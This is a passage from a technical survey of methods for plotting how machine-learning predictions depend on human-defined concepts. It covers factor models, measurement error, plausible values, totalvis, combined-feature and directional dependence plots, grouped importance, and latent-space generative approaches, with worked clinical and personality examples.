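Clinicians can instead label a set of cases as having the concept or not, and a classifier trained on those labels can then score everyone else. Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022), in *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, point out that this approach requires enough labelled examples of every concept and can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. Concept activation vectors, which use labelled examples to find a concept inside a neural network, have the same limitations. Yes-or-no labels also cause a problem for dependence curves, because the classifier's probability measures confidence that the concept is present, so a moderately ill patient and a severely ill one may both score close to 1.

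In their own method, clinicians answer questions about features instead of patients. They applied it to a random forest that predicts death from any cause in patients who had taken a treadmill stress test. The clinician first names one feature for each concept. An algorithm then proposes seven more per concept, one at a time, and the clinician accepts or rejects each. The algorithm favours features that would help a simple model of the concepts reproduce the forest's predictions and that resemble features the clinician has already accepted. A clinician would accept insulin as a sign of diabetes but reject it as a sign of hypertension, even if adding it made the hypertension concept more predictive.

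A shorter version of the study, published under the spelling El Shawi and Al-Mallah, reports 98% accuracy for recognising the concepts, compared with 85% for classifiers trained on labelled patients. But the second author compiled the correct list of features for each concept, and a simulated clinician, not a real one, accepted whatever was on it. The result therefore shows that the algorithm can find a known list in few questions, but it is weak evidence that practising doctors would agree on the list.

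A concept counts as present if any of its features is, so one positive feature gives the same score as seven, and a curve plotted against that score would have only two points. The lists also show how hard it is to move one of these concepts alone. A body mass index above 30 is enough to switch on three of the five: obesity or diabetes, abnormal blood fats, and cardiometabolic disease. Six of the seven features for hypertension are medications, so an analyst who moves that concept is mostly changing prescriptions.

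Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that a concept in tabular data should specify values as well as features. For example, they define financial instability as an income between $15,000 and $25,000 together with debt above $5,000. They criticise an earlier method for selecting features without saying which values make up the concept, and the same objection applies to the groups in a Concept Tree. A region defined by ranges of values can also capture a combination that a sum score can hide. If a score adds debt to reversed income, a poor person without debt and a rich person with large debts can have the same total, although neither lies in the region.

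Karolczak and Stefanowski propose no algorithm for finding such regions, and say that tabular methods still lack one that works across domains. A region also only divides cases into those inside and those outside, so to draw a curve, the analyst would have to add a measure of how close each case is to the region.

*Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score five concepts that the researchers had defined, including sleep, daytime activity and cardiac stress. For each week of data from a student's ring, watch and phone, the model received a table comparing that week with the student's previous 28 days. It rated how abnormal each concept looked on a scale from 0 to 1 and had to name the table entries that supported its rating. The prompt did not include the student's mood, which was the prediction target.

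The researchers ran the prompt three times, took the median rating, and gave more weight in training to ratings on which the runs agreed. Ratings that agree across runs are stable but may still be wrong, and no clinician labelled the weeks. On the mood data, models trained with the language model's scores had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.756, compared with 0.721 for models trained with scores from a conventional anomaly detector. On a smaller depression dataset, both kinds of model scored 0.765.

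The final network learns to produce both the concept scores and the probability of high negative mood from the same sensor data. The dependence curve is conditional because it plots that probability against a concept score across the test weeks without altering anything. Predicted risk rises with abnormal sleep and falls with abnormal regularity of activity. The network computes the probability in a separate branch that does not use the scores, so editing a concept score would not change the prediction.

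The second result also shows that the axis is hard to label. The score measures departure from a student's habits, and the researchers suggest that less regular activity may reflect a more engaged week. A high score is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, so the curve should not have a label such as "poor activity".

### Testing whether one latent variable is enough

If the factor model fits well, one latent variable can account for the correlations among the indicators. Researchers often also assume that the indicators affect later outcomes only through that variable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call this assumption the structural interpretation and show that data can contradict it, even though the latent variable is unobserved.

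Suppose that the condition is the only link between the symptoms and death. Patients who later die then differ from survivors in their symptoms only because they differ in C. If their average C is higher by 0.5, each symptom should be higher by 0.5 times its loading. Dividing each symptom's gap by its loading must therefore always give the same number:

(E[xᵢ | died] − E[xᵢ | survived]) / λᵢ = (E[xⱼ | died] − E[xⱼ | survived]) / λⱼ.

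With loadings of 0.8, gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would satisfy the equation, while gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 would violate it. The same must hold for any other variable in place of death, such as a randomly assigned treatment, and the analyst does not have to adjust for confounders. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt give two statistical tests:

- The first estimates the loadings from the data. It needs at least three indicators and assumes independent errors.
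- The second does without the loadings. It works with two indicators, but the other variable must have at least three levels. It checks whether the gaps keep the same proportions from one level to the next.

They applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, the five-item questionnaire that includes the item on regret. Earlier research had found that a single factor explained much of the variation in the answers. In a large American study of older adults, the risk of dying within four years was 0.74 times as high for people in the top third of the scale as for people in the bottom third. Individually, four of the items had risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85, but the ratio for the regret item was 0.98, or practically no association. The first test, on 12,135 people, rejected the structural interpretation with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. The second test, which used a four-level variable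 combining survival with exercise, also rejected it.

The result means that no single quantity called life satisfaction, measured by these five items, accounts for the items' relations with death. It does not identify the correct structure, which might involve several latent variables or direct effects of particular items. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't conclude that the scale is bad.

After a rejection, a curve against the total score can still show the average prediction at each score correctly, but the same rise in the total can change the prediction by different amounts, depending on which items rise. Suppose a mortality model lowers its risk score by 0.1 for each point on the first four items and does not use the regret item. A person's total rises by four whether they gain one point on each of the first four items or four points on the regret item alone, but the risk score falls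 by 0.4 in the first case and stays the same in the second. The analyst should draw separate curves for the two groups of items, or keep one curve and state how much each item changes along it. Dropping the regret item might help, but the remaining four could still behave differently with another outcome.

The test should use an observed outcome rather than the model's own prediction, because a test on predictions mostly measures how the model weights the indicators. In the three-symptom example, a model that returns only x₁ would fail because patients with high and low predictions differ more in x₁ than in x₂, even though one condition produces all three symptoms. Model A would pass because it weights the symptoms equally, although it reads them directly. Passing on an observed outcome would not prove that there is a single axis, but passing across many outcomes and treatments would be reasonable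 support for one.

### How measurement error changes the slope

Even when one latent variable is enough, the score only approximates it. The score is the mean of the three symptoms, which equals 0.8C plus the average of three noise terms. Its variance is 0.64 + 0.36/3 = 0.76, of which C contributes 0.64. The reliability, the share of the score's variance that comes from C, is therefore 0.64/0.76 = 0.842. The correlation between the score and C is the square root of this, 0.918.

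Model A adds up the three symptoms, so its prediction is three times their mean, which is the score. The score's standard deviation is √0.76 = 0.872, so the prediction rises by 3 × 0.872 = 2.62 per standard deviation of the score. It rises by 2.4 per standard deviation of the condition, C. The curve against the score is steeper because patients with high scores tend to have upward noise in their symptoms as well as more of the condition, and the prediction includes that noise. The condition accounts for 2.20 of the 2.62 and the noise for 0.41, with the remainder due to rounding.

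Measurement error is usually expected to have the opposite effect, because it flattens the relation between a score and an outcome that depends on the condition itself. For example, an outcome equal to 2.4C has a slope of 2.4 × 0.918 = 2.20 against the score. The table compares the two situations for a straight line and a parabola, where z is the score in standard deviations.

| Quantity averaged | Against C | Against the score |
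|---|---|---|
| Prediction of Model A | 2.4c | 2.62z |
| Prediction of the product model, x₁x₂ | 0.64c² | 0.76z² − 0.12 |
| An outcome equal to 2.4C | 2.4c | 2.20z |
| An outcome equal to 0.64C² | 0.64c² | 0.54z² + 0.10 |

The product model's prediction dips below zero at an average score because the symptoms of patients with the same mean must balance out. If one symptom is above the mean, the others are below it on average.

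Comparisons between predictions and outcomes depend on whether they are plotted against the score or the true condition, C. The best possible prediction of 2.4C from the symptoms and the outcome itself both have a slope of 2.20 against the score. Against C, the prediction's slope is 2.02 and the outcome's is 2.4. A model that makes the best use of noisy symptoms would therefore appear to depend too weakly on the condition if plotted against C. Plotting both predictions and observed outcomes against the score gives a fairer comparison.

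When the question is about the condition, the analyst can correct the prediction curve. Patients with C = c have standardised scores with a mean of 0.918c and a variance of 0.158. Averaging the curve over that distribution turns 2.62z into 2.4c and 0.76z² − 0.12 into 0.64c². The correction is exact here because the mean of the symptoms contains all the information the symptoms carry about C. The correction relies on the factor model, so wrong loadings would make it wrong.

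### Plausible values

Another way to allow for error is to draw several possible values of the latent variable for each case. For example, suppose a patient has symptoms of 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.8. Under the factor model, this patient's C is normally distributed around 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.40. Random draws from that distribution are called plausible values. Across all patients, these draws have the same variance as C, whereas the best single estimates vary less than C does.

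Song and Hong combined plausible values with neural networks. They drew five values per case, trained three networks on each of the five datasets, and averaged the predictions. In their theory, when a single score replaces the latent variable, the share of variance it can capture is the reliability ρ for a linear relation, ρ² for a quadratic component, and ρ³ for a cubic one. At the reliability of 0.842 in the three-symptom example, these shares are 84%, 71% and 60%, so measurement error hides curvature more than it hides an overall trend.

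The simulations had 18 conditions, combining three shapes of relation, two levels of reliability and three sample sizes. Each method's score measured how closely it recovered the true function, with 1 as perfect. For the quadratic relation with low reliability and 1,000 cases, plausible values reached 0.932, factor scores 0.868, and networks given the true latent values 0.942. For an S-shaped relation, the results were 0.937, 0.899 and 0.945, in the same order. Part of the advantage of plausible values over factor scores came from averaging 15 networks instead of three, but with equal numbers of networks it was still 0.060 for the quadratic relation and 0.030 for the S-shaped one. The advantage almost disappeared when reliability was high.

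Plausible values did not predict the outcome better, and in most conditions they did slightly worse. Song and Hong had expected an improvement when they preregistered the study. They showed that no improvement is possible when the measurement model is correct, because the factor score already holds all the information in the indicators. They say they worked out this explanation after seeing the result.

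They also analysed 10,000 personality questionnaires, predicting Openness from Extraversion, Emotional Stability and Agreeableness, each measured by ten items. Their partial dependence plot sets Extraversion to each of 50 values and averages the predictions over 500 people each time. To compare networks trained on different kinds of score, they put the standardised factor score on the horizontal axis, so one unit is one standard deviation.

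The units still differ on this common axis. A person one standard deviation above average in true Extraversion has an expected standardised factor score of about 0.95, because the score's reliability is 0.909. Song and Hong therefore redrew the factor-score curves, using the expected score for each true level. Plausible values need no such adjustment, since they vary as much as the latent variable. In the upper half of the range, the adjustment increased the typical gap between the plausible-value and factor-score curves from 0.19 to 0.26 points on the Openness scale. Both gaps are far smaller than the typical prediction error of 6 points. All the curves mostly rise and bend upwards, but the networks explain only about 5% of the variation in Openness.

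These networks take latent scores as inputs, so Song and Hong could use an ordinary partial dependence plot with Extraversion as a single feature. Their method does not explain an existing model that takes the thirty answers separately. Training a new network on the scores would show how Openness relates to Extraversion, which may differ from how the existing model uses the answers.

An analyst could still use the draws, although Song and Hong did not test this. The analyst would draw plausible values of C for each patient, keep the existing model's prediction from that patient's real symptoms, and plot the predictions against the draws. If the factor model is correct, the draws have the same relation to the symptoms as C itself, and Model A's slope is 2.4 instead of 2.62.

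The draws must use every input that carries information about the condition, including inputs that are not indicators. In the four-input model, x₄ has a correlation of 0.5 with C. If the analyst draws C from the symptoms alone, the draws understate this correlation and the conditional slope is 2.82. Drawing C from both the symptoms and x₄ gives the correct slope of 2.9.

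## Moving many input features together

A concept score sets each case's position on the horizontal axis. To draw the curve, the analyst also has to choose how to change a dozen separate inputs to change the score, since different combinations of changes can raise it by the same amount. Totalvis sets a weighted sum of the features to chosen values. The combined features effect plot copies the symptoms of one real case into all the others, and the directional dependence plot adds the same change to every case.

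### Totalvis

Seedorff and Brown (2021) based totalvis on principal components analysis. After the first component, the weighted sum with the greatest variance, further components capture the remaining variation, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. There are as many components as features, so the analyst can convert a full set of components back into features. Au and colleagues describe the procedure in these steps:

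1. Calculate the principal components of the features and choose one to study.
2. Choose an evenly spaced grid of values for that component.
3. Give the component the first grid value in every case, and leave the other components alone.
4. Convert the components back into features, run the model and average the predictions.
5. Repeat for the other grid values and join the averages into a curve.

In Model A, all pairs of symptoms have the same correlation, so the first component weights the three symptoms equally. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√3 = 0.577. The component is

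p = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/√3.

The patient with symptoms of 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8 has p = 2.4/√3 = 1.39. Setting p to 1.73 raises the sum of the symptoms to 3. The other components, which record how the symptoms differ from one another, stay the same, so the new symptoms are 1.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Model A's prediction is always √3 times p, so the curve is 1.73p. The standard deviation of p is 1.51, so the slope is 2.62 per standard deviation. The slope was the same for the mean of the symptoms, because p is that mean multiplied by √3.

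For the product model, x₁x₂, each symptom equals p/√3 plus the patient's own deviation from the mean. The deviations of two symptoms have an average product of −0.12, so the curve is

p²/3 − 0.12.

This is the parabola that the single-symptom plots did not show. In standard deviations, it equals 0.76z² − 0.12, which is the previous section's curve against the score.

The result depends on which features are used to calculate the components. In the four-input model, x₄ might be the dose of a medication. If the analyst includes it, the first component has weights of 0.53 for each symptom and 0.40 for the dose. A move that raises every symptom by 0.8 then raises the dose by 0.61, and the prediction rises by 3.01. This differs from both the indicators-only slope of 2.4 and the conditional slope of 2.9 because the weights reflect how the inputs vary together, not how the dose changes when the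 condition changes. If the analyst instead calculates the components from the symptoms alone and leaves the dose at its observed values, the result is the indicators-only curve.

Brenning (2021), in *Transforming feature space to interpret machine learning models*, also draws effect curves for principal components. The general idea is to treat the components as if they were the model's inputs. If T converts features into components and T⁻¹ converts them back, then

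g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z))

returns the model's prediction for any set of components z. The analyst can draw any single-feature plot for g, including ICE curves and accumulated local effects. Totalvis is its partial dependence plot.

T can be any invertible transformation, so the first coordinate could be a clinician's severity score. But even for the same model and score, the curve depends on the other coordinates, because they determine what stays fixed. For example, a model might return only x₁, and the first coordinate might be the mean of the three symptoms. If the other coordinates are differences between symptoms, raising the mean by 1 raises every symptom by 1, so the prediction rises by 1. If the other coordinates are x₂ and x₃, x₁ has to rise by 3 to raise the mean by 1, so the prediction rises by 3.

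### Combined features effect plots

The combined features effect plot of Au and colleagues takes its symptom combinations from real cases:

1. Choose a group of features and calculate a score from them.
2. Copy one case's values on the scored features into every other case's record, and leave the remaining features alone.
3. Run the model on all the records and average the predictions.
4. Plot a point with the case's score on the horizontal axis and this average on the vertical axis.
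5. Repeat for every case.

Steps 2 and 3 are group replacement. In the four-input model, for example, one patient has symptoms of 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and a dose of 0.2. We give every record these three symptom values but keep its own dose. The doses average zero, so the patient's point has a height of 2.4, whereas the patient's own prediction is 2.6. With the dose averaged out, Model A's points all lie exactly on the line 1.73p.

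The product model gives a cloud of points instead. Patients with symptoms of (1.1, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5, 1.1) have the same mean, 0.8, but their points have heights of 0.55 and 0.40. The average height at that mean is 0.52. The standard deviation of the heights grows from 0.27 at a mean of 0 to 1.02 at a mean of 2.

More data would not narrow this spread, because the model's output depends on which symptoms are high as well as on their mean. A smoothed line through the points estimates the indicators-only curve against the score. The points should stay visible behind the line, since a wide spread is a sign that the score leaves out much of what the model uses.

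Each point requires a prediction for every case, so 500 cases require 250,000 predictions. Totalvis with 20 grid values requires 10,000. Using a random sample of the cases in step 2 would reduce the number of predictions.

Au and colleagues usually calculate the score with a method that gives many features a weight of zero, which makes the score easier to read. In their 2021 preprint, they copied the whole group, including features with zero weight. In the 2022 journal version, they copied only the features with non-zero weights. If the score for Model A used only x₁ and x₂, copying those two would give a rise of 1.6 per unit of the condition, and copying all three would give 2.4. An analyst who asks about the condition therefore needs to copy every indicator, including any that the score leaves out.

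### Directional dependence plots

Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, extend partial dependence plots to changes in several features at once. The steps are:

1. Write down a list of changes v, with one number per feature and zeros for features that should not move.
2. Multiply the list by a number t and add the result to every case.
3. Run the model and average the predictions.
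4. Repeat for other values of t.

The curve is

F(t) = E[f(x + t·v)],

where x now stands for all the features of a case.

Inouye and colleagues give v a length of 1, which means that the squares of its entries add up to 1. If the three symptoms move equally, each entry is 0.577, and Model A's prediction rises by 3 × 0.577 = 1.73 per unit of t. A one-unit rise in the condition raises each symptom by 0.8, so the corresponding list is (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), with a length of 0.8 × √3 = 1.39. Multiplying 1.73 by 1.39 gives the familiar 2.4. The slope depends on what one unit of the horizontal axis stands for:

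| One unit on the axis | Change in each symptom | Slope for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of distance | 0.577 | 1.73 |
| One unit of the condition | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| One standard deviation of the mean symptom score | 0.872 | 2.62 |
| One unit of every symptom | 1 | 3 |

All four rows describe the same finding. A slope per unit of distance is hard to interpret because it changes with the units of the features. For example, if a dataset records sleep in minutes instead of hours, a list with equal entries moves sleep by a sixtieth as much. An axis in units of the condition avoids this problem, but it requires the loadings from a factor model.

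The list v should contain the loadings, not factor-score weights, which favour the most precise symptoms. Suppose three symptoms have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which give weights of 4.74, 2.22 and 0.67. For a model whose prediction equals the third symptom, the correct slope is 0.5. Using the weights as v, scaled so that the first symptom still moved by 0.9, would move the third symptom and the prediction by only 0.13.

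The list also shows what else we have chosen to change. In the four-input model, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0) gives the indicators-only slope of 2.4. If x₄ is a medication dose that rises by 0.5 with the condition, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5) gives the causal slope of 2.9.

A directional plot shifts everyone by the same distance instead of bringing everyone to the same amount. For Model A this makes no difference to the slope. For the product model with v = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the curve is

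0.64 + 0.64t²,

whereas the curve against the condition is 0.64c². At t = 0 nobody has moved, so the height is the model's average prediction for the actual patients, 0.64.

The difference matters more for x₁x₂x₃, the product of all three symptoms. The curve against the condition is 0.512c³, which is flat at the centre. The directional plot gives

1.54t + 0.51t³,

with a slope of 1.54 at the centre. Both are correct. A patient with an average amount of the condition is on the flat part of the cubic curve, but most patients are on steeper parts, so shifting all of them raises the average. The directional plot therefore suits a question such as "What happens to predictions if the whole population becomes slightly more ill?" To draw a curve against the amount itself, the analyst moves each case by the distance that brings it to the chosen amount. Totalvis does this along the direction of a principal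 component.

### Choosing a component by its variance or by the outcome

In the three-symptom example, the condition is the main source of variation, so the first principal component captures it. Real datasets often contain larger sources of variation that have little to do with the question. Au and colleagues therefore prefer a supervised component, one they choose for its relation to the outcome. They use sparse supervised principal components, a method that finds a weighted sum of features that depends strongly on the outcome, with a penalty for using many features. With a suitable setting, the method can also detect curved relations.

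They compared this with two unsupervised methods, sparse principal components and totalvis, on simulated data. Each dataset had 500 cases and 50 features. The first ten features were highly correlated, and the correlations weakened until the last ten were nearly uncorrelated. The outcome was a factor Z plus noise, where

Z = X₅ − 2X₈ − 4X₂₅ + 8X₄₇ + 4X₄₉.

The two features with the largest combined influence, X₄₇ and X₄₉, are among the ten nearly uncorrelated features, so a method based on shared variation tends to miss them. Au and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times and fitted a random forest of 2,000 trees each time.

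The mean squared error between the true and estimated factors was 0.7 for the supervised component and 1.9 for the unsupervised one. The true factor has a variance of about 100, so these errors presumably refer to rescaled values. If both factors had a variance of 1, the errors would correspond to correlations of about 0.65 and 0.05, which would mean that the supervised component recovered a good part of the factor and the unsupervised one almost none. In the effect plots, the average trend was close to the true one for the supervised component and varied around zero for the unsupervised one.

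For totalvis, the trend was negative instead of positive in almost half the samples. Au and colleagues call this misleading, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing all its weights leaves its variance unchanged and flips the curve left to right. The comparison also favours the combined plots, because they fitted the trend lines for those plots against the true factor, which an analyst would not have, while the totalvis curves are plotted against the estimated component. The simulation is good evidence that the first principal component can miss the factor that drives the outcome, but weaker evidence that totalvis gets the direction of an effect wrong. The analyst should orient the component so that it rises with a symptom known to rise with the condition.

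A second simulation had two uncorrelated sets of 20 features and two factors:

Z₁ = 3X₃ − 2X₈ − 4X₁₃ + 8X₁₈ and Z₂ = 2X₂₅ + 4X₃₅.

The outcome was Z₁ + Z₂² plus noise. With supervised components, the average line for Z₁ matched the truth almost exactly. With unsupervised sparse components, the line rose only slightly, and the curve for Z₂ was further from the truth than with supervised components. Totalvis gave a falling trend for Z₁ in most samples and a parabola for Z₂ that was too steep on average. A component's sign is arbitrary, which could explain the falling trend but not the excess steepness, because reversing the sign does not change a symmetric parabola.

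These simulations define the factor to recover as the one that drives the outcome, whereas a clinician may ask about depression specifically. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, which records poor sleep, although depression affects all three symptoms equally. A linear supervised component weights the symptoms by their covariance with the outcome, in the proportions 1 to 0.64 to 0.64. A strong penalty on the number of features removes the second and third symptoms. The resulting plot changes only poor sleep and shows a slope of 1 per unit. This is correct for poor sleep, but depression raises the prediction by 0.8 per unit.

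The unsupervised component weights all three symptoms equally here and recovers the condition as well as their mean does. Neither unsupervised nor supervised components are reliable in general, because the features' shared variation, or their relation with the outcome, may come from something other than the concept. It is safer to fix the concept score first, using experts' lists, a factor model or labelled cases. Au and colleagues say that their plot can use other methods of calculating the score, so a score fixed in advance requires no other changes. A supervised component is still useful for exploring what the model uses within a group, as long as it is labelled with the features that have large weights.

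### Grouped importance and the smartphone study

Before drawing a curve for a group, it helps to check whether the model depends on the group. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how much the prediction error rises. The grouped version shuffles all the features in a group as a block, so each case receives another case's complete set of symptoms.

Suppose Model A predicts its outcome perfectly. Shuffling x₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and the errors from shuffling each of the three symptoms separately total 6. Shuffling all three together gives 13.68. The effect is larger because the symptoms tend to be high or low together, so their errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

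Au and colleagues compare this measure with four others. The first shuffles every feature outside the group and measures how much lower the error is than when all features are shuffled together. The second is a Shapley value for the whole group. The last two require training new models. One uses a model trained without the group, and the other uses a model trained on the group alone and compares its error with the error from guessing the average.

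They applied all five to smartphone data from 624 people. The 1,821 features fell into five groups, and a random forest predicted Conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being reliable, orderly and cautious. The table shows importance in units of mean squared error.

| Group | Shuffle the group | Shuffle everything else | Shapley value | Train on the group alone | Train without the group |
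|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App usage | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Overall phone usage | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| Communication and social | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Music | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.019 | 0.001 |
| Mobility | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.000 |

App usage ranks first on every measure, but the effects are small. A model trained on app usage alone had a mean squared error of 0.519. Always predicting the average would give roughly 0.56, so app usage reduces the error by about 7%. The values for training on one group alone also varied between test sets, with standard deviations of about 0.07 to 0.08, larger than any value in that column.

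Au and colleagues also combined groups one at a time, each time adding the group that reduced the error most. Over 100 random splits of the data, app usage was added first 82 times and overall phone usage 18 times. Using both reduced the average error to 0.513.

Au and colleagues then drew combined features effect plots. The first component for app usage consists of four closely related measures of how much a person uses weather apps. Predicted Conscientiousness rises with this component, and they suggest that conscientious people may like to prepare for bad weather. The second component measures the number of different apps used per day, and its relation to the prediction is not monotonic. Predictions fall as overall phone usage or music listening increases.

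The weather-app result is a real example of the problem with supervised components. Someone who asked how the prediction depends on app usage would get a curve for weather apps, because those are most related to the outcome. The mean predictions in that plot span only about 0.03 points on the trait scale, while the model's typical error is √0.519 = 0.72 points. The plot can suggest a hypothesis about weather apps, but the trait prediction hardly depends on them.

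Importance values can also mislead when groups carry similar information. In one simulation, Au and colleagues made the second group of features a near copy of the first, and added an independent third group with less influence on the outcome. Shuffling gave importances of 2.64, 2.57 and 1.75. Training without the first or second group barely raised the error, because either could replace the other, while training without the third raised it by 1.01. A group of symptoms could likewise look dispensable if the model also receives a diagnosis, because training without the symptoms shows only whether a new model needs them. Shuffling the symptoms shows whether the existing model uses them.

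Comparing concepts is harder still. In another simulation, three groups of features had equal true influence, but the features were more strongly correlated within some groups than others. With a random forest, the shuffling measures gave the most weakly correlated group less than half the importance of the most strongly correlated one, on average. Dividing a group's importance by its number of features, as some researchers recommend, can reverse a ranking. Au and colleagues give an example in which a group with two useful features out of six scores 1.1 and a group with one useful feature out of two scores 0.55. After division, the scores are about 0.18 and 0.27.

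### Searching for directions automatically

Inouye and colleagues designed directional plots mainly to find unexpected behaviour in a model. The analyst first defines a measure of how interesting a plot is, such as its distance from the closest curve that only rises or only falls. A greedy search then looks for the direction that scores highest:

1. Find the single feature whose plot has the highest score.
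2. Take every pair of features and try rotating the direction by various angles within that pair, which can bring a new feature into the direction or change the balance between two features.
3. Keep the rotation that raises the score most, without exceeding a set number of features.
4. Repeat until the score stops improving.

In tests on randomly generated models whose best direction was known in advance, the search found that direction in 100% of simulations when directions could involve only one feature, 97% with up to two and 98% with up to three. On a random forest for loan applications, the search reached a score of 0.0016, compared with 0.0007 for the best of 10,000 random directions. These are good results for combinations of a few features, but they do not show that the search would work for a direction involving a dozen symptoms.

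For one application in the German loan data, the search found that the model's score was least monotonic when the loan amount and the applicant's age changed together. Inouye and colleagues also compared a random forest, a gradient boosted tree model and a neural network, all with an accuracy of about 62%. For this comparison, they changed only one feature at a time and searched over 100 applications for the worst case. The two tree-based models were nearly monotonic even in their worst cases, but the neural network was far from monotonic. The partial dependence and ICE plots with the greatest variance did not reveal this problem.

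Most of these plots show a single case, so they are closer to ICE curves than to averages. The worst application out of 100 can reveal a fault that deserves attention, but it is little evidence of how often the fault occurs.

The search can also maximize the difference between two versions of a model. For a model that predicts reoffending, Inouye and colleagues compared each prediction with the prediction after changing only the person's recorded race. The difference changed sign as time served in prison varied. They warn that any significant conclusion would have to consider how race relates to the other features.

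A loan officer would not recognise loan amount and age as a single concept. Like a supervised component, an automatic search finds combinations that affect the model's predictions, but someone still has to interpret them. For a question about a condition, the search works better as a second step. The analyst first draws the curve for the chosen concept, then searches among the concept's indicators for a direction in which all symptoms worsen but predicted risk falls. For the model x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the curve for the condition rises by 0.8 per unit and looks reasonable. The search would find that worsening x₃ alone lowers the predicted risk, which a clinician may want to question.

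For images, Inouye and colleagues search among the latent values of a generative model instead of the raw pixels.

### Binary, integer and mixed symptoms

The examples so far use symptoms that can take any value, but many medical records contain yes-or-no symptoms, coded 1 and 0, or ratings such as 0 to 3. For such data, totalvis and directional plots can produce values that no patient could have. Au and colleagues note that converting components back into features may turn integers into fractions.

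A patient with only the first of three yes-or-no symptoms is coded (1, 0, 0). With equal weights, raising the component by 0.577 adds a third to each symptom, giving (1.33, 0.33, 0.33). Decision trees usually split such a feature at 0.5, so a tree-based model's prediction stays the same. A second step of the same size gives (1.67, 0.67, 0.67), and the model now makes the same prediction as for a patient with all three symptoms. The resulting jump in the curve depends on where the trees split. A logistic regression would give a smooth curve, but it would also be making predictions from values no patient can have, such as two-thirds of a symptom.

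Ratings with several levels cause less trouble, especially if there are many of them. The analyst can round each altered rating to the nearest allowed value and then recalculate the score, which rounding may change. Rounding does not solve the problem for yes-or-no symptoms, because it has the same effect as the tree's threshold.

Group replacement works with all these types because it copies values that a real patient has. It also preserves rules within the group, such as a severity rating that must be zero when the symptom is absent. However, the score can be hard to plot or define. A count of three yes-or-no symptoms has only four possible values, so the points form four columns, and a box plot for each column is easier to read than the individual points. For categories without an order, such as type of pain, a weighted sum has no clear meaning. Au and colleagues say that the analyst then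 needs a scoring method that can handle categories.

Inouye and colleagues developed directional plots for continuous features. The German loan data have 7 numeric and 13 categorical attributes, and Inouye and colleagues trained their models only on the numeric ones. If a group mixes laboratory values with yes-or-no symptoms, an analyst can't drop the symptoms without losing half the group's indicators. Moving the laboratory values along a direction while leaving the symptoms unchanged would create patients whose tests worsen without any new symptoms. Group replacement changes both together. But it provides few points at severe levels if few patients are severely ill, whereas totalvis and directional plots can extend the curve as far as the analyst likes, including into regions with no data.

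## Moving the concept with a generative model or rewritten text

The methods so far change columns that are meaningful on their own, such as symptoms. Photographs and restaurant reviews have no such columns, so changing a concept in them means producing a whole new input. The analyst needs a generative model to produce a new image, or a person or language model to rewrite the text.

### Why a straight line through pixels or words fails

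A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit has 784 features. The point halfway between a picture of an upright 1 and a picture of a slanted 1 in pixel space is their average, which shows two faint strokes crossing each other instead of a 1 with half the slant.

Adding the same change to every picture doesn't work either, because the pixels that express a concept differ from picture to picture. The pixel changes that draw glasses on one face would draw them across the chin of a face that sits higher in the frame.

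Text has no halfway points between "the lobster was excellent" and "the lobster was terrible". Swapping words by a fixed rule is also unreliable, because replacing "good" with "bad" lowers the opinion in "the food was good" but raises it in "the food was not good".

### Dependence plots in a latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model with two neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of latent values, z. The decoder, G, turns such a list back into an input. Small changes in z usually give another plausible picture, so the analyst can move z instead of the pixels:

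1. Encode each case to obtain its z.
2. Choose a direction v in the latent space and add t times v to z.
3. Decode the result into a new input.
4. Run the original model on that input.
5. Average the predictions over the cases, and repeat for other values of t.

The curve is

F(t) = E[f(G(z + t·v))].

In the three-symptom example, the latent values are C and the three noises, and the equation for the symptoms acts as the decoder. Moving only C again gives Model A a slope of 2.4. Adding t·v shifts every case by the same distance, as it does in directional plots in raw features. To plot against the amount of the concept, the analyst instead sets the concept's latent value to c in every case.

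A real encoder loses some detail, so the decoded picture G(z) differs slightly from the original even at t = 0, and the model may respond to that difference. The curve should therefore start at the model's prediction for the reconstruction, not for the original.

Inouye and colleagues tried latent directions on handwritten digits, one picture at a time and without averaging. They trained a VAE with ten latent values and a separate network that classifies the digits. Starting from a picture of a 1, they searched for three directions:

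- The direction along which the predicted probability of a 1 changes most adds curves and loops to the stroke, and the probability drops steeply.
- The direction along which it changes least keeps the general shape of a 1.
- The least monotonic direction turns the digit into a 5 and a 3, and the probability goes up and down along the way.

The falling probability in the third curve is the right response, because the digit itself changes. The line alone would look like a fault, so Inouye and colleagues print the decoded images along the horizontal axis. Someone has to look at these images to name each of the three directions.

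Some concepts need no learned generator because a formula can produce them. The plot's horizontal axis is then a known quantity, such as an angle. Inouye and colleagues also rotated, blurred and recoloured a stop sign for a traffic sign classifier with 97% accuracy. Changing saturation and contrast together hardly affected the prediction, which suggests that the classifier ignores colour. The classifier failed when the sign was partly rotated but recovered when it was almost upside down.

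### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept that is either present or absent. Let I be an image, g the process that produces images from concepts, and C equal 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Then

CaCE = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

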